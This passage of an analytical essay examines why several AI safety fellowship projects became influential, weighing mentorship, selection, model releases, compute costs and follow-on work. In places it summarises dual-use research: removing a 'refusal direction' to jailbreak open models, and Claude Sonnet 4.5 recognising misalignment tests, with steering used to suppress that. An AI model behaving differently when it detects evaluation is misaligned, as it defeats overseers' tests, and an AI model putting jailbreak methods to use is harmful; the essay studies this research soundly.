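With a correlation of 0.5, five cases are equivalent to 5/3, or fewer than two, independent cases. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but even a moderate correlation would leave very little evidence.

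The links also don't show whether the results came from the mentors' ability or the fellows'. Arditi and Cloud might have succeeded because good mentors trained them, or they might have done well under almost anyone. Panickssery doesn't fit neatly into either group because she went from fellow to mentor within about a year. Her example suggests that a good mentor needn't be very senior. Nanda similarly said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that junior researchers can often mentor newcomers quite well.

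### How often do mentors' projects succeed?

Assessing a mentor's taste requires knowing how many of their projects failed. Nanda gives some of the most useful figures. In 2025 he wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers over the previous three years and had supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. If all 15 are among the MATS papers, at most half of those papers had reached a top conference by then. The final share could be higher because many of the papers were too recent to have finished peer review.

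That is an impressive record for people who were often new to the field, but it is weak evidence about big successes. Of the more than 30 papers from Nanda's stream, only one is among the five cases. His other highlights include a paper on transcoders, another tool for studying a model's computation, which came out nine months before Anthropic's better-known work on them. So he seems to reliably produce publishable research, though it rarely becomes very famous.

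A mentor who supervises many papers will also have more big successes by chance. Suppose that every fellowship paper has a 1 in 30 chance of becoming famous, whoever the mentor is. The chance that a mentor has at least one famous paper after *k* papers is

1 − (29/30)ᵏ

This is about 10% for a mentor with three papers and 64% for one with 30. The second mentor would seem to have much better taste, though the two are equally good by assumption. A fair comparison needs the number of projects each mentor has supervised, including those that never became papers. Turner and Cloud list their stream's best-known results and where some of its former fellows now work, but not the total number of projects. Such totals don't seem to be public for Evans, Marks or Lindsey either.

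Conference acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which a second committee would have rejected half of the papers selected for special attention. He warns that a well-known co-author doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct, and says he is sure that at least one of his own recent papers is substantially false.

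Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was "mostly luck". He had entered the field when it was tiny but growing fast, a situation in which people can soon be among the most experienced without being exceptionally good. This may be partly modesty, but it is a reason not to treat a mentor's seniority as proof of good research taste.

### What studies of other sciences found

There are few fellowship cases, so research on mentorship in older sciences offers better statistics. The main difficulty is that successful mentors attract talented students, who might have done well anyway. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) tried to address this by comparing mentors who seemed similar while training their students. It used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017.

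The researchers grouped mentors who matched on 11 measures, including field, publications, citations, number of students and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. They counted only those prizewinners' students who had graduated before the prize, so the students couldn't have chosen their mentor because of it. If matched mentors attract equally talented students, a later difference between the students should come from something the future prizewinner taught them or did for them.

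In the raw data, students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the ratios fell to 2.1 (the prize model's coefficient is 0.732, and e^0.732 is about 2.1) and 1.4. These are ratios of odds, which are close to ratios of probabilities when an outcome is rare. The adjusted figures are safer than the raw ones, but they might be too low because they adjust for the student's own citations and co-authors, which a good mentor may have improved.

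Ma and colleagues couldn't match the students' talent directly, so they assumed that similar mentors get similar students. Some checks support this assumption. The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and a sample with IQ data showed no significant difference between them. But these checks are rough, and a future prizewinner might have been better at spotting promising students in ways that neither check would detect.

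Ma and colleagues suggest that the prizewinners passed on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down, such as how to select a problem and frame a question. This is close to what Nanda means by taste. But Ma and colleagues didn't measure those skills, and prizewinning mentors may also have helped by introducing students to influential people or supporting them for awards.

Two of their findings don't match the fellowship cases well. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than the others, averaging 28 a year compared with 37. Their advantage came later, whereas the fellowship results became famous within months or a few years. Students also did best when they studied different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them, but fellows usually work on a mentor's agenda and publish with the mentor.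 The study is therefore evidence that good mentors improve careers, but only weak evidence that they produce quick successes.

*Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) looks at a much smaller amount of contact. It tests whether researchers benefited from writing even one paper with a top scientist within three years of their first publication. Top scientists were those in the most-cited 5% of their field. The data covered 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics whose careers lasted at least 20 years.

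They paired junior researchers who had a top co-author with others who didn't but had similar numbers of papers and citations and were at similarly prestigious institutions. Each field had between 468 and 1,602 pairs. To exclude the direct benefit of the shared paper, they counted only citations to work published after the first three years. Over the next 17 years, those with an early top co-author received 15% more citations in neuroscience and 38% more in physics, with the other two fields in between.

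The benefit was largest for people without other advantages. Among researchers outside the top 10% for early citations, productivity and institutional prestige, 15.7% of those without a top co-author became top scientists, compared with 27.2% of those with one. For researchers in the top 10% on all three, a top co-author made no difference. The effect was much smaller in models that covered everyone and adjusted for early record, with odds ratios from 1.14 to 1.19. At an odds ratio of 1.15, a 25% chance of becoming a top scientist would rise to about 28%.

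Li and colleagues say they can't rule out that top scientists choose to work with the best students, though they think the collaboration itself is the more plausible cause. Their sample also leaves out everyone who quit research early. One likely mechanism is repeated access to top scientists, because juniors with one top co-author later wrote more papers with others. Arditi and Cloud followed similar paths, and this could happen even if the mentor's research judgement was only average.

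Two other data sets suggest that later and additional mentors matter. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than graduate mentors did. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and found that doctoral students with several supervisors did better than those with one. Supervisors with different expertise made both success and failure more likely. Arditi had at least three mentors, so his career fits this pattern, but the 2020 study measured success by how many doctoral students a person later supervised, not by whether they wrote a famous paper.

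### Problem, selection, supervision and audience

Taste is only one thing a mentor may provide. A mentor can suggest a good problem, select able fellows, supervise the work well, or bring an audience that notices the result. Any of these would produce the same pattern of famous papers from a few streams, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

The simplest test of how well mentors choose problems would be to have them rank the planned projects in writing before a cohort starts, by how much they expect each to matter, and compare the rankings with the results a few years later. Nanda already advises new researchers to write down predictions about their own ideas. Without such a record, the main source is a mentor's memory, and few mentors are as open as Nanda about a success they didn't foresee. Programs could also compare mentors' ideas with fellows' ideas in the same stream.

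Selection is probably the strongest alternative to taste as an explanation. In the process Nanda described in 2025, applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. Around 32 of them then join a five-week paid online phase, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight go on to the 12-week research phase, chosen largely for their work in the sprint. Five of the eight in the summer 2025 cohort had little earlier experience in this kind of research, so he doesn't choose people only for their past records. He has seen all of them do research before he admits them to the main phase, and people who do well in a two-week sprint may well go on to write good papers under another mentor.

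This process could also help measure the effect of selection. Candidates just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally able, so if those who got in did much better afterwards, the program itself probably helped. With about eight places a round, this comparison would need data from several rounds. It would also underestimate the program's effect, because many rejected candidates still get help. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

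The effect of supervision is hard to judge from fellows' own accounts, because mentors choose which testimonials to publish. Turner and Cloud advertise their stream as having some of the highest mentor investment in MATS, with a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes for each fellow, a team lunch and occasional meetings with Cloud. Former fellows praise them warmly, and one from the activation addition project writes that Turner encouraged her to take her own ideas seriously. Comparing the same mentor's results in seasons with more and fewer fellows would be more informative. Ma and colleagues found that mentors with many students had less successful students, which fits the idea that a mentor's time matters.

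Researchers could measure the effect of an audience by comparing papers that received similar scores from reviewers who didn't know who wrote them. If the papers with famous mentors later gained many more citations, the mentor's name would probably explain some of the difference. This wouldn't work well for the refusal paper because the forum post came out first, so reviewers could easily have known whose work it was.

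## Did new open models and tools decide the timing?

Turner's team could not have steered GPT-2-XL if OpenAI had kept its weights private. Releases of models and tools may therefore explain the five cases better than research taste. On this view, a release makes a batch of easy experiments possible, and whoever is starting a project at the time can do them first. If so, each result should follow soon after a release it needed, and several teams should often reach the same result at about the same time.

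### How long the models had been available

The table labels a release "necessary" if the core finding would have been impossible without it, and "convenient" if an older or different model would have worked.

| Result | Main models and tools | Available since | First public version | Necessary or convenient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | GPT-2-XL | November 2019 | May 2023 | Open weights necessary, this model convenient |
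| Contrastive activation addition | Llama 2 Chat | July 2023 | December 2023 | Convenient, since weaker open chat models existed |
| Refusal direction | Llama 2 Chat, then Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama 3 | July 2023 to April 2024 | 2023 (one model), April 2024 | An open chat model that refuses was necessary, the later ones convenient |
| Reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning | OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3, first Llama models | December 2021, February 2023 | September 2023 | Fine-tuning necessary, OpenAI's service convenient |
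| Persona vectors | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | July and September 2024 | July 2025 | Convenient |
| Subliminal learning | GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, Qwen 2.5 | April 2025, September 2024 | July 2025 | Convenient, though GPT-4.1 gave the clearest results |

Activation addition fits the theory worst, because GPT-2-XL had been public for three and a half years and Subramani's team had already steered a smaller GPT-2 in 2022. The reversal curse could have been found almost two years earlier. Finding it didn't depend on OpenAI, since Allen-Zhu and Li found it in models they had trained themselves.

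"Subliminal Learning" came out about three months after GPT-4.1, the shortest gap among these results. But other researchers later found the effect in a Pythia model that had been public since 2023, and Cloud's team demonstrated it in a small digit-recognition network that someone could have trained many years ago. The release of GPT-4.1 may still have helped, because the effect was large and consistent in that model, and a weaker effect in a small model might have gone unnoticed.

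The refusal direction fits the theory best. Finding it required an open model with safety training, and the first write-up appeared within months of Llama 2's release. Zou's team had already studied a related direction in a single model, so part of what was new about the paper was that Arditi's team tested 13 models from five families. They could do this only because several companies had released chat models within a year.

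Some experiments have to wait for a new model because older ones don't show the behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored perfectly on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, partly because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting this vector seemed to make the model stop treating the tests as tests. Nanda says nobody could have studied this a year earlier. Turner's team had already used the same subtraction method in 2023, so the timing depended on the new model.

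### How sparse autoencoders work

The fellowship work on sparse autoencoders depended on open models and then became a tool for other researchers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open model, has 512 numbers, so it fits only 512 perpendicular directions. But if few concepts are active at once, the model can use many more directions that overlap slightly.

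A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions from recorded activations. It converts an activation *x* into a longer list of numbers *c*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of *M* is a direction of length one, called a feature, and the matching entry of *c* is the strength of that feature. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to reduce

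loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α* × (sum of the entries of *c*)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features or large amounts of them.

For example, with three features in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the network could write the activation (3, 4) as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. Both are exact, but the entries add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the third feature alone. The formula gives this answer when *b* = (−4, −4, 0), because *Mx* is (3, 4, 5), adding *b* gives (−1, 0, 5), and ReLU turns that into (0, 0, 5).

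The autoencoder learns concepts without a researcher specifying them. This is its main difference from a steering vector or a persona vector, which requires the researcher to choose a concept first.

### What Cunningham's team found

The team needed a way to check thousands of features, so they used a method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier in 2023. GPT-4 reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

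On average, the features scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was clear in the early layers of Pythia-70M and almost gone in the last. Individual scores varied a lot, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features in an early layer, which the team listed in arbitrary order. One of the higher-scoring features responded to words starting with "w". Another was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which had no predictive value.

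The features also affected the model's behaviour in sensible ways. One was active on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. In another test, the larger Pythia-410M completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to". The researchers could change its answer by editing fewer features than directions found by principal component analysis, a standard way to split up activations.

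Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much information the autoencoder loses. When they replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means the model became much worse at predicting text.

The open Pythia models were convenient for this project but not essential, since GPT-2 would also have given access to activations. The newest part was the scoring method, which needed a model as capable as GPT-4 to write descriptions. The persona vectors project similarly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its prompts. Both projects studied an ordinary open model and used a recent proprietary model for work that would have taken people far too long.

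### Google DeepMind's negative results

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published a test of whether this work had produced something useful. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples.

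The team hoped that autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. A probe that can use every activation might learn accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a few meaningful features should capture harmful intent itself. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others, with about 4,000 examples in each set.

The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. Cunningham's team had seen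 the same weakness in a much smaller model.

Smith and colleagues did find one use for the autoencoders, which helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before the final comparison. The correction also helped the ordinary probes, which slightly favoured them in the comparison. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

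DeepMind's team reduced its work on improving autoencoders but kept using them as a tool and said they weren't useless. By the end of 2025, Nanda had a clearer view of where they help. He considers them "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but steering vectors and linear probes work better for detecting or changing a concept the researcher already has in mind. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), by researchers elsewhere, recommends the same division of labour.

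OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment is an example of such a discovery. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. The researchers picked the 1,000 features that grew most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. One of these was the "toxic persona" feature, and the team hadn't needed to guess that it existed. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had weakened most. Strengthening some of these made misaligned models behave better.

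### A laboratory method made public

The circuit tracer came about in the opposite way, when fellows turned a company's method into a public tool. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to trace which features inside a model lead to a particular output. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then built a free version for open models, with Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Anthropic released it on 29 May 2025.

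The method relies on transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input and can therefore replace that part of the model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain the procedure:

1. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
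2. Run the model on a prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and hold the attention patterns at the values they take in this run. Each feature's input is then a simple weighted sum of earlier features.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, and remove the small contributions.
4. Label the remaining features, then change some of them to see whether the output changes as expected.

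The contribution of a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a* is the feature's activation and *w* is the weight connecting the two. If a feature for Michael Jordan has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature for basketball, it contributes 2. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

Because step 2 fixes the attention patterns, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The error terms can also hide an important part of the calculation.

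Fellows made this method public, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes it as the company's own recent research, and Hanna and colleagues credit the algorithm to Ameisen's team. Both sources contradict Anthropic's current statement to applicants that fellows also introduced the method. The fellows widened access with software that handled models with 14 billion parameters and could also run in a web browser through Neuronpedia. Earlier public software for finding such circuits had worked only on models with up to 2 billion.

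The fellows relied on several earlier releases. Their Gemma graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained and published, of a type that comes from a 2024 paper from Nanda's MATS stream. The fellows' software builds on TransformerLens, a library that Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022. In this case, every component was recent and necessary, and the tool appeared within months of the method.

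Other researchers have used it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied it to planning in language models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted the approach to a Gemma model that also takes images. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that a group called OpenMOSS has extended circuit tracing to include attention, which addresses the limitation from step 2.

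### When several teams got there together

Other groups fairly often reached similar results at about the same time. Kenneth Li's group developed a steering method in the same year as Turner's group. Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023, weeks after Cunningham's paper. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, produced another open version of Anthropic's circuit-tracing method at about the same time as Hanna and Piotrowski.

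Three groups published evidence of the reversal curse within about two months of each other. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic were first, in August 2023, and the papers by Berglund's team and by Allen-Zhu and Li followed in late September. Grosse's work overlaps only partly with the other two papers, because his team measured the influence of training examples and didn't test whether models could answer reversed questions.

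Three such papers appeared within two months, but no single model release could have prompted them all, because they used different models. Grosse's team used Anthropic's own, Berglund's used GPT-3 and Llama, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs from scratch. It's more likely that many researchers had become interested in what language models learn from their training data after ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the question seem urgent.

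The sparse autoencoder results have a clearer common cause, a published idea that had made the next step fairly obvious. Both teams built on *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, and Cunningham's team also followed an early report by Lee Sharkey and two colleagues that tested the approach.

In the closest race, Anthropic fellows lost to OpenAI. The fellows, working under Lindsey, were using sparse autoencoders in May 2025 to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They stopped when they learned that OpenAI's team had similar results, and later published what they had as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). Neuronpedia credits the project's autoencoders to Andy Arditi on its page *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)*.

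| | Anthropic fellows | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | GPT-4o |
| Features in each autoencoder | about 131,000 | 2.1 million |
| Autoencoder's training data | Web text, chats and a few misaligned examples | Web text only, but about 200 times as much data |
| Where they measured the change | Last token of the prompt | Average over the whole prompt |

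Despite these differences, both teams found features for sarcasm and for the "evil" characters that people ask chatbots to play in jailbreaks. When the fellows removed ten such features from one layer, their models gave misaligned answers much less often, though they still gave some. But in Llama, the features also grew considerably after fine-tuning on good advice, so part of the change may have been unrelated to misalignment.

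The two open models had been available for at least eight months, and OpenAI used its own, so a new model didn't prompt this work either. The first emergent misalignment paper, from February 2025, probably did. Both teams then applied the same existing tool to the same new puzzle and got similar answers within about four months.

Being beaten by OpenAI may have helped the fellows, who might otherwise have spent the summer finishing their first project. Arditi's next known project, persona vectors, had the same mentor and used the same two open models, but it replaced the laborious search through thousands of features with a difference in means for a trait chosen in advance.

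The episode also suggests that teams converge more often than the public record shows. A team that learns it is second usually has little reason to publish, and these fellows' work is known only because they chose to share unfinished results. No rival team seems to have publicly claimed the subliminal learning result at the time, but others may still have been close.

### Same tools, different results

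Even when a result depended on a new release, far more people had access to that release than used it well. The three MATS cohorts from winter 2022-23 to winter 2023-24 had 181 places. By MATS's lists, 12 fellows, or about 7%, worked on the papers on activation steering, the refusal direction, the reversal curse, and out-of-context reasoning, although the others could download the same models.

The figures for Anthropic's program are similar. Two of the five cases came from it, and they involved four of its more than 200 participants so far. More than 65% of participants have published something from their fellowship, so most of the other participants weren't failures. Many also took part too recently for their papers to have become widely known.

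These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because some fellows worked on theory or policy and had no use for the models. The releases may still have mattered, since a result can depend on a tool that most people use for something else. But given these percentages, access to new models doesn't explain well why these particular fellows succeeded. GPT-2-XL is the most extreme example, since anyone with a suitable computer could have tried adding "Love" minus "Hate" to it from late 2019 onward.

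## How much did compute, time and follow-on work contribute?

Anyone can download an open model, but running experiments on it takes computing power and months of free time. Fellowships pay for both, and they now pay much more than they did when fellows produced the five cases.

### What the programs paid for

The refusal project's cohort, in winter 2023-24, had no published compute budget. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) write in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS reimbursed computing costs and that a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, paid fellows $4,800 a month. This was $30 an hour, down from $40 the summer before. The cut let MATS admit about 18 more people. A survey of alumni suggested that the lower pay would have deterred few of them, since on average they would have come for $2,160 a month.

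Anthropic's first cohort of fellows produced the persona vectors and subliminal learning papers. Anthropic offered each fellow $2,100 a week, and the cohort shared a budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for compute, human data and other research costs. Fellows had to work with open models and public APIs rather than Anthropic's internal models.

By 2026, Anthropic was offering fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. MATS has raised its compute budget even faster, as its announcements for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and winter 2027 show.

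| Program and round | Length | Stipend | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023-24 | about 10 weeks of research | $4,800 a month | Costs reimbursed |
| Anthropic, first cohort (2025) | 6 months | $2,100 a week | about $10,000 a month, including other research costs |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
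| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month (technical) or $8,000 (other) |

The largest budgets therefore came after the famous results and can't explain them.

### What the experiments cost

Compute use is easiest to estimate for the refusal direction work, because Arditi and colleagues describe their hardware. They ran most experiments on eight Nvidia A6000 graphics processors (GPUs) with 48 gigabytes of memory each. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on one GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, and the team used four GPUs at once for models of that size.

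Finding a direction took about five minutes on one GPU for each of the nine smaller models and an hour on four GPUs for each of the four larger ones, or about 17 GPU-hours in total. The team reports that jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5, which implies at most $1.25 per GPU-hour. At that price, finding the directions in all 13 models would cost about $21.

Testing the directions and exploring dead ends must have cost more, but even a hundred times as much would be only $2,100. The programs may not have paid even that, since the paper's acknowledgments list Florian Tramèr, who wasn't an author, as providing compute. The fellows' time cost far more than the compute, as MATS advertised a stipend of $12,000 for each fellow who completed that winter's training and research phases.

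Fine-tuning takes more computing than finding a direction. A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations is

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to change the weights takes about four.

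Suppose a fellow trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 number lists, as in several subliminal learning studies. If each example has 100 tokens and the model goes through the data ten times, *D* is 10 million, and the total is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

An Nvidia A100, a common GPU for this work, performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training reaches a third of that speed, the run takes 70 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it costs about $2.30.

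A real run provides a check on this figure. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with LoRA in about ten minutes on one A100, going through 243 examples four times. At the same time per example, the number-list run, which processed 100,000 examples rather than 972, would take 17 hours and cost $34. This is probably too high, because their examples were full answers to requests and likely much longer than a list of numbers. A realistic cost is between $2 and $34.

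LoRA matters here mainly because it saves memory. Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for this model, which is more than a single 80-gigabyte A100 can hold. With LoRA, the fixed weights take only 14 gigabytes, and the small trainable matrices add little.

The table gives similar estimates for all five cases. Each covers one run of the central experiment and leaves out failed attempts, staff and most of the evaluation.

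| Result | Central experiment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Two short runs of GPT-2-XL per vector | Less than $1 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Less than five minutes on one GPU per vector | Less than $1 |
| Refusal direction | Finding the directions in 13 models | about $21 |
| Reversal curse | Fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on 4,000 short documents | about $60 |
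| Persona vectors | Writing and grading 4,000 answers per trait | about $10 |
| Subliminal learning, open model | Fine-tuning on 10,000 number lists | $2 to $34 |
| Subliminal learning, GPT-4.1 | The same, through OpenAI's service | about $250 |

The GPT-3 figure assumes 50 tokens per document, ten passes and a price of $30 per million tokens. The GPT-4.1 figure assumes $25 per million tokens. For persona vectors, five pairs of system prompts, with 40 questions per prompt and ten answers per question, would give 4,000 answers at an assumed quarter of a cent each. Any of these prices could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion.

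A team with a small budget could have produced any of these results. The closest to an exception is subliminal learning in GPT-4.1, where 100 runs would cost about $25,000. An unfunded student couldn't pay that, but two fellows in Anthropic's first cohort had a share of about $80,000 over four months. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano was also available, and 100 runs on an open model would have cost at most $3,400. The budget may still have helped indirectly. Cloud's team found the effect much less consistently in Qwen than in OpenAI's models, so a team that could afford only Qwen might have given up on a real effect.

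### From the start of the program to publication

| Result | Program dates | First public versions | Peer-reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Winter 2022-23 | Forum post, May 2023; preprint, August 2023 | – |
| Contrastive activation addition | Summer 2023 | Preprint, December 2023 | ACL, August 2024 |
| Reversal curse | Winter 2022-23 or summer 2023 | Preprint, September 2023 | ICLR, May 2024 |
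| Out-of-context reasoning | Winter 2022-23 or summer 2023 | Preprint, September 2023 | – |
| Refusal direction | SPAR, 2023; MATS, November 2023 to March 2024 | First write-up, 2023; forum post, April 2024; preprint, June 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Persona vectors | From March 2025 | Preprint, July 2025 | – |
| Subliminal learning | From March 2025 | Preprint, July 2025 | *Nature*, April 2026 |

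A dash means that no peer-reviewed version is known.

The refusal project has the best-documented timeline. Nanda's fellows started with a month of online training on 20 November 2023 and did their main research in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024. The forum post came out about six weeks later. The NeurIPS paper deadline was 22 May, and the preprint followed in June. So the team announced its result and finished the paper after the main program had ended, when many of its cohort were on extensions.

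MATS ran that extension from 1 April to 25 July 2024 and accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement and had to find their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two funders of AI safety work. The refusal paper lists support for Arditi from AI Safety Support, which paid the MATS stipends, and from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund grant may well have paid for his extension, though the paper doesn't list the months it covered. The same fund also supported Obeso, who was not in MATS.

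The other MATS papers also came out after their programs. The contrastive activation addition preprint appeared in December 2023, well after the summer program, which had a four-month extension. Turner's team published its forum post in May, after a program that began in winter and lasted about three and a half months. It's unclear who paid for the last months of work on these papers or on the reversal curse.

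Fellows describe the extension as the time when papers get written. Those on the 2024 extension generally felt that ten weeks had been enough to build momentum but not to produce publishable results. MATS reports that about 75% published something and that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper. However, it describes the 57% in one place as a share of the whole group and in another as a share of those who had published, which would be 43% of the group. These rates can't show how much the extra months helped, because only 18 of the 36 fellows answered the later survey and the selection process had already favoured promising projects.

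Neither Anthropic project needed an extension to produce its first version. Both preprints appeared about four months after the cohort began in mid-March 2025, with roughly two months of the program left. Persona vectors may have taken even less time, since Arditi was still working on sparse autoencoders in May. Anthropic later shortened the program to four months, which would have been just enough time for both preprints. But the *Nature* version of the subliminal learning paper came out about seven months after the fellowship was due to end, and part of the work on it was probably done outside the program.

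Extra time seems to have been important for finishing these papers, but it doesn't distinguish them from less famous ones, because most fellows now get it. According to MATS, 75 of 98 fellows in one recent cohort continued into a six-month extension, which the program now pays for itself. Fellows in the winter 2027 cohort can apply for 6 to 12 more months at $7,680 a month, plus compute. MATS has also started a residency of up to two years for experienced researchers because it thinks some safety problems need years of work.

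MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which included the people behind activation steering and the reversal curse. Of the 72 who replied, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. On another question, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The 78% includes people who answered only "possibly", fewer than half of the alumni replied, and the most common publication was a forum post. The survey is therefore better evidence that MATS gets people to publish than that it produces famous results.

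### Who did the follow-on work

A result can also become influential because of what other people do with it. Follow-on research on the five cases comes from four main groups.

| Group | Example | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| The same authors | Chen and Arditi's follow-up experiments on preventative steering | A measurement of how much the method interferes with learning new facts |
| The same mentor's later fellows | *Connecting the Dots*, by Astra fellows under Evans | Evidence that models can infer facts that no training document states |
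| Outside academics | Zhao and colleagues' study of harmfulness and refusal | Evidence that models represent the two separately |
| Laboratories | Golovneva and colleagues' reverse training, at Meta | A remedy for the reversal curse |

Citation counts alone don't show which group mattered most, because the older papers have hundreds of citations each and most of those must come from outsiders. It's more informative to ask who developed each result's main uses or changed how researchers understand it.

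Outsiders clearly did the follow-on work on the refusal direction. They were the academics who refined the original claim and hobbyists, who don't belong to any of the four groups. Arditi moved on to other projects.

Outsiders also did most of the later work on the reversal curse, including developing the successful remedies. Berglund's team had given them a simple, well-defined problem.

Activation steering is a more mixed case. Fellows in the same program wrote the second paper, but outsiders ran most of the large comparisons. Those comparisons made the method more influential as a research tool and baseline, but weakened the case for using it as a practical safeguard.

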